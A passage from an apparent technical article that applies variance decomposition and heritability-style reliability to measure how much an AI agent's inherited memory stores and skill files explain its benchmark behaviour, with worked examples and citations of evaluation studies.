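The total variance of a pass-or-fail outcome with average p is p(1 − p), which here is 0.422 × 0.578 ≈ 0.244. Having the skills therefore explains 0.0069 / 0.244, or 2.8%, of the variance in single-run outcomes. The other 97% includes noise, differences between tasks, models and harnesses, and variation in how much skills help from task to task.

The same calculation gives much larger shares for a single task, or for a behavior that the file directly concerns.

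| Outcome of one run | Without the skill | With the skill | Variance between arms | Total variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a SkillsBench task | 33.9% | 50.5% | 0.007 | 0.244 | 3% |
| Passes the flood-risk task | 1.9% | 68.5% | 0.111 | 0.228 | 49% |
| Uses the Viper library | 50% | 100% | 0.063 | 0.188 | 33% |

The last row comes from Han and colleagues' runs with and without the Viper skill. The Viper skill and the flood-risk task are among the most striking cases in their benchmarks, so these shares are unusually high.

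A share also depends on what counts as one observation. A share for averaged scores can't be compared with a share for single runs, because averaging over many runs removes noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives an example in which language models judge whether answers are safe. Repeating the same judgment produced a lot of variation in the ratings of individual answers, but less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating.

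### Crossing many stores with many tasks

Comparing one file with no file shows only what that file does. To measure how much lineages differ because of the files they carry, researchers would need many stores, such as the complete memory directories of 20 lineages. They would test every store several times on each task in the same large set, with the model and harness fixed. They would have to vary whole stores rather than single files because, as *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) points out, the effects of individual skills don't add up to the effect of a library.

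Each result is then a sum of five parts:

Y = mean + store + task + store×task + noise

- The **mean** is the average over all stores, tasks and repeats.
- The **store** term is how far one store's average over all tasks lies from the mean.
- The **task** term is the same for one task's average over all stores, so it measures difficulty.
- The **store×task** term, called the interaction, is how much better or worse a store does on a particular task than its store and task terms predict.
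- The **noise** is the difference between one run and the average of many runs with the same store and task.

Writing V for the variance of each term, the total is V(store) + V(task) + V(store×task) + V(noise), and the share can be calculated in two ways:

share without interaction = V(store) / total

share with interaction = [V(store) + V(store×task)] / total

The first includes only a store's average advantage across all tasks. The second includes every effect that changing the store has on the expected result, including gains on one task that are offset by losses on another.

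Suppose that two stores have these true success rates on two tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Store B | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Each store's average rate is 10 points from the mean, so V(store) = 0.1² = 0.01. Each task's average is 20 points from the mean, so V(task) = 0.04. Adding the mean, store and task terms gives 50 + 10 + 20 = 80% for store A on task 1, but the true rate is 90%. The true rate in every cell differs from its sum by 10 points, so V(store×task) = 0.01. The noise is the average of p(1 − p) over the four cells, which is 0.19. The total variance is 0.25, of which the store explains 4% without the interaction and 8% with it.

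The choice of formula can greatly change the share. If store A succeeded 80% of the time on task 1 and 20% on task 2, and store B did the reverse, the share would be 0% without the interaction and 36% with it.

In a real experiment, researchers see only pass counts, and the average of R repeats still contains noise with a variance of V(noise) / R. With five repeats in the first example, that is 0.19 / 5 = 0.038, almost four times the true interaction. Calculating the interaction directly from the observed averages would therefore greatly overstate it. Standard methods for estimating variance components, such as the one Messing uses, subtract this noise variance.

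### What a single run per arm leaves open

With one run per store and task, no method can separate the interaction between store and task from noise. In Han and colleagues' experiment, 30.8% of the pairs had different test results with and without the skill, but noise alone could produce a rate that high. If an unchanged agent passes a task with probability p, two of its runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 32% when p is 0.8.

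*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports three runs of an unchanged system, in which the outcome varied on 7% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 21% to 22% with DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o. When three pass-or-fail results aren't all the same, two of the three pairs disagree, so two runs would differ on about 5% to 15% of tasks on average. Subtracting those figures from 30.8% wouldn't give the effect of the skills, because the models and tasks were different, and because Han and colleagues counted a change in any of a task's checks, which is more likely to vary by chance than a single pass-or-fail result.

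The largest differences are just as ambiguous. In the 240 of Han and colleagues' pairs where the scores differed by at least 50 points, the run with the skill did better in 122 and worse in 118. Noise would produce an even split, but so would skills that help on some tasks and hurt on others. Some of the 118 worse runs had missing or misplaced files, but these are weak evidence by themselves that the skills did harm. Han and colleagues found no such files in the matching runs without skills, but those runs had all scored at least 50 points higher. A fairer comparison would count missing or misplaced files in the 122 runs without skills that did worse. Han and colleagues plan to repeat each run, which would settle the question more directly.

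*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) explains that slow pages and server errors add to the noise on web tasks. A method that makes more model calls has more chances to run into them, so adding memory could change the amount of noise as well as the average result.

Repeating an experiment shows how stable its measured effects are. In *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026), skills learned from whole tasks lowered success by 1.3 points when written as text and by 8.6 points when written as code. In a second run with the tasks reshuffled, the drops were 1.6 and 6.9 points. The effects for individual models and benchmarks correlated at 0.71 between the two runs. If the noise in the two runs was independent and equally large, about 71% of the variance in the measured effects was repeatable and 29% was noise. These percentages describe how effects vary between models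 and benchmarks; they do not measure how much individual runs vary because of their stores.

### What published decompositions cover

No study appears to have crossed many memory stores with many tasks and repeated runs to estimate the share of behavioral variance that the stores explain. Several studies have made this kind of estimate for other kinds of text in the context or for other parts of an agent.

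*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same equation, with models and prompts in place of stores and tasks. Twelve models each answered ten versions of a prompt asking for things to do with a plastic bottle, 100 times per version. Some versions differed only in wording or contained typing errors, while others gave an example or told the model to act as a highly creative person. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas.

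| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model×prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Text in the context can evidently explain a large share of the variance in behavior. But each originality score averages about 48 ideas, which removes much of the noise and raises the other shares of the variance. The experiment also had only one task and no agents, so it can't show how a text's effect varies between tasks.

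*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompt for each question only in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a given model answered correctly, and question difficulty accounted for the rest. Each version ran only once, so that half includes run-to-run noise and is an upper limit on the effect of the changes. A study of memory stores would need a similar control. If rewording a store changed behavior as much as replacing it with another lineage's store, the variance between stores would have little to do with what the lineages had learned.

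*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning strategies on one model, and twelve models with one prompting setup, repeating each test 30 times on six benchmarks. Differences between benchmarks, systems and questions, together with their interactions, explained most of the variance. Repeat effects explained only 1.2% in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. These figures understate how much results vary between runs, because a repeat effect is a whole run of a benchmark going better or worse than usual. If a model gets one question right in the first run and wrong in the second, most of that change goes into the unexplained remainder, which was 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models. The study tested Reflexion, one of the ten strategies, as a complete method and didn't compare different sets of reflections.

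For agents, differences between repeated runs can account for much more of the variance. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave agents each question 64 times. On the hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that require tools, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time, and differences between repeats of the same question made up about 70% of the variance. GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time, and these differences made up about 37%.

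*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published result for text that tells an agent how to do its work. Its agents had to find and run specialized scientific models for tasks such as using images to estimate how far away galaxies are. They ran five times on every task in each of 432 configurations, which varied the information in the prompt, how reasoning was handled, instructions to check the answer, the time limit and the model size. Among completed runs that clearly beat a trivial answer, 46.1% of the variance was between configurations and the rest was between repeats. Across all completed runs, the share between configurations was 39.4%.

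The information ranged from nothing beyond the task description to a full recipe, which is much like a human-written skill loaded in full. It had the largest effect of the five factors on all three tasks in this analysis. Wiedmann and colleagues didn't publish a variance share for it, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The average scores at the best and worst levels of information differed by 1.5 to 1.9 times the standard deviation between repeats. When four levels are used equally often and the best and worst differ by r standard deviations, the variance between levels is at least r²/8 times the variance between repeats. Combined with the share of variance between configurations, this implies that information explained at least 15% to 24% of the variance within each task. The estimate is rough because some configurations finished more often than others.

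The recipe also removed noise. On the galaxy task, every completed run with the recipe matched the reference score. At the other levels of information, 66% to 92% of completed runs did not clearly beat a trivial answer. In the five-part equation, noise is equally large for every store, so the equation would not capture this kind of benefit.

Wiedmann and colleagues didn't vary memory, which they list as a factor for future work. *Mini-Psych-Agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory configurations with three models on 25 psychological tasks, using five random seeds. One configuration had no memory, and the others supplied the full history, the six most recent records, the six most relevant records, or summaries of past events. On the 17 tasks with a best answer, the four types of memory raised the proportion of best choices by an average of 7.5 percentage points.

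Cao and colleagues emptied the memory before each run, so no agent inherited anything. They also didn't calculate what share of the variation in behavior came from memory. They report that differences between seeds made up about 2% of the variance of the pooled memory effect, which is an average over tasks and models. This doesn't mean that memory explains the other 98% of the variation in behavior.

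*Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) comes closer to treating the store as a factor. Its agents build up memory as they work, so changing the task order changes what they remember. On ALFWorld, task order produced a standard deviation of 1.8 points in the overall score, compared with 1.1 for the model's random sampling. Squaring these gives variances of 3.24 and 1.21, so order accounts for 73% of the two combined. The comparison used only five seeds, and order also determines how much experience an agent has when it reaches each task. Because the scores are averages over many tasks, sampling would account for a much larger share in single runs.

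Data from Huang and colleagues' study of inherited skills could provide a better estimate. For each model and benchmark, the study crossed five stores with many tasks and three repeats. Five stores are too few to estimate V(store) precisely, but the data could separate the store-by-task interaction from the noise.

Lin and colleagues' results suggest that V(store) may be very small when the stores differ only in which model wrote them. They found a 3.1-point range between writers. Even if half of the stores were at each end of that range, V(store) would be 0.0155² ≈ 0.00024, or about 0.1% of the variance in single runs when the pass rate is near 50%. The interaction could still be much larger.

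### The analogy with heritability

In the comparison with heritability, stores correspond to genes and tasks to environments. Heritability is a share of variance, so a trait can depend on genes and still have low heritability, which often causes confusion. For example, genes direct the growth of five fingers on each hand, but most of the variation in adults' finger counts comes from accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low.

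Likewise, if every lineage carries the same flood-risk skill file, V(store) is zero and so is the share, even though nearly every attempt at that task would fail without the skill. A low share can mean that stores have little influence or that the stores in the sample are alike.

The share also depends on how common each store is and how much the stores differ. The 2.8% for SkillsBench applies when half of the runs have skills. If only one run in ten did, the same 16.6-point effect would explain 1.1%. Haase and colleagues' prompts explained little of the variation in the number of ideas partly because none was designed to change that number. A set of prompts that asked for anywhere from 5 to 50 ideas would presumably have explained most of the variation.

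A share measured with one model may not hold for another. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated their experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had a larger effect than the information. The share also depends on the choice of tasks. Adding very easy and very hard ones raises V(task), which lowers the store's share of the total even if the store's effect is unchanged.

Lineages that copy their files unchanged are like clones, because each successor inherits the complete store, including any entries that work only in combination. If each run rewrites the files, successors inherit only the part of their advantage that survives the rewriting. A variance decomposition based on fixed copies would then overstate how closely successors resemble earlier runs.

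### Choosing between lineages

Selection can work even when stored state explains a small share of the variance in single runs, because selection can use averages. For two lineages with the SkillsBench pass rates of 33.9% and 50.5%, the skills explain 2.8% of the variance in single runs. If each lineage attempts one task and a coin toss settles ties, the better lineage wins 58% of the time. If each attempts 87 tasks, the better lineage has the higher average about 99% of the time.

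With many lineages, the useful quantity is reliability, the share of the variance in their average scores that comes from lasting differences between stores. When every lineage attempts the same tasks, difficulty affects them all equally and drops out:

reliability = V(store) / [V(store) + V(store×task) / n + V(noise) / (nR)]

Here n is the number of tasks and R is the number of runs per task. The table uses the variances from the worked example (0.01, 0.01 and 0.19).

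| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 33% |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 68% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 71% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 83% |

For the same number of runs, more tasks are slightly better than more repeats, because repeats don't reduce the interaction. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend more tasks for the same reason when measuring a single agent. The benefit is much larger in that case because differences in task difficulty don't cancel out. Some repeats are still necessary to estimate the noise.

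Plant and animal breeders use reliability to predict how much of a selected group's advantage its offspring will keep. If the selected lineages score 12 points above average on ten tasks, their successors should score about 4 points above average on new tasks of the same kind. If the 12-point lead comes from 100 tasks instead, they should keep about 10 points. The prediction assumes that the successors load the same files and use the same model and harness.

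If ten lineages had identical files and the noise variance were 0.19 per task, the best of them would on average score nearly 7 points above the group's mean on 100 tasks. Its successors would, on average, keep none of that lead. Running the leading lineage again on new tasks would show whether its lead came from its files or from chance.

The interaction between store and task determines how widely useful a selected store is. In the example where store A is good at the first task and store B at the second, selecting on the first task alone would always favor store A. Its successors would do better than store B's on the first task but worse on the second. Keeping both stores and using the better one for each task would raise success from 50% to 80%, while selecting one store by its overall average would gain nothing.

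Selection also uses up the variation it depends on. If every lineage copies the winner's files, V(store) falls to zero, and further selection can't improve the group until some runs write something new.
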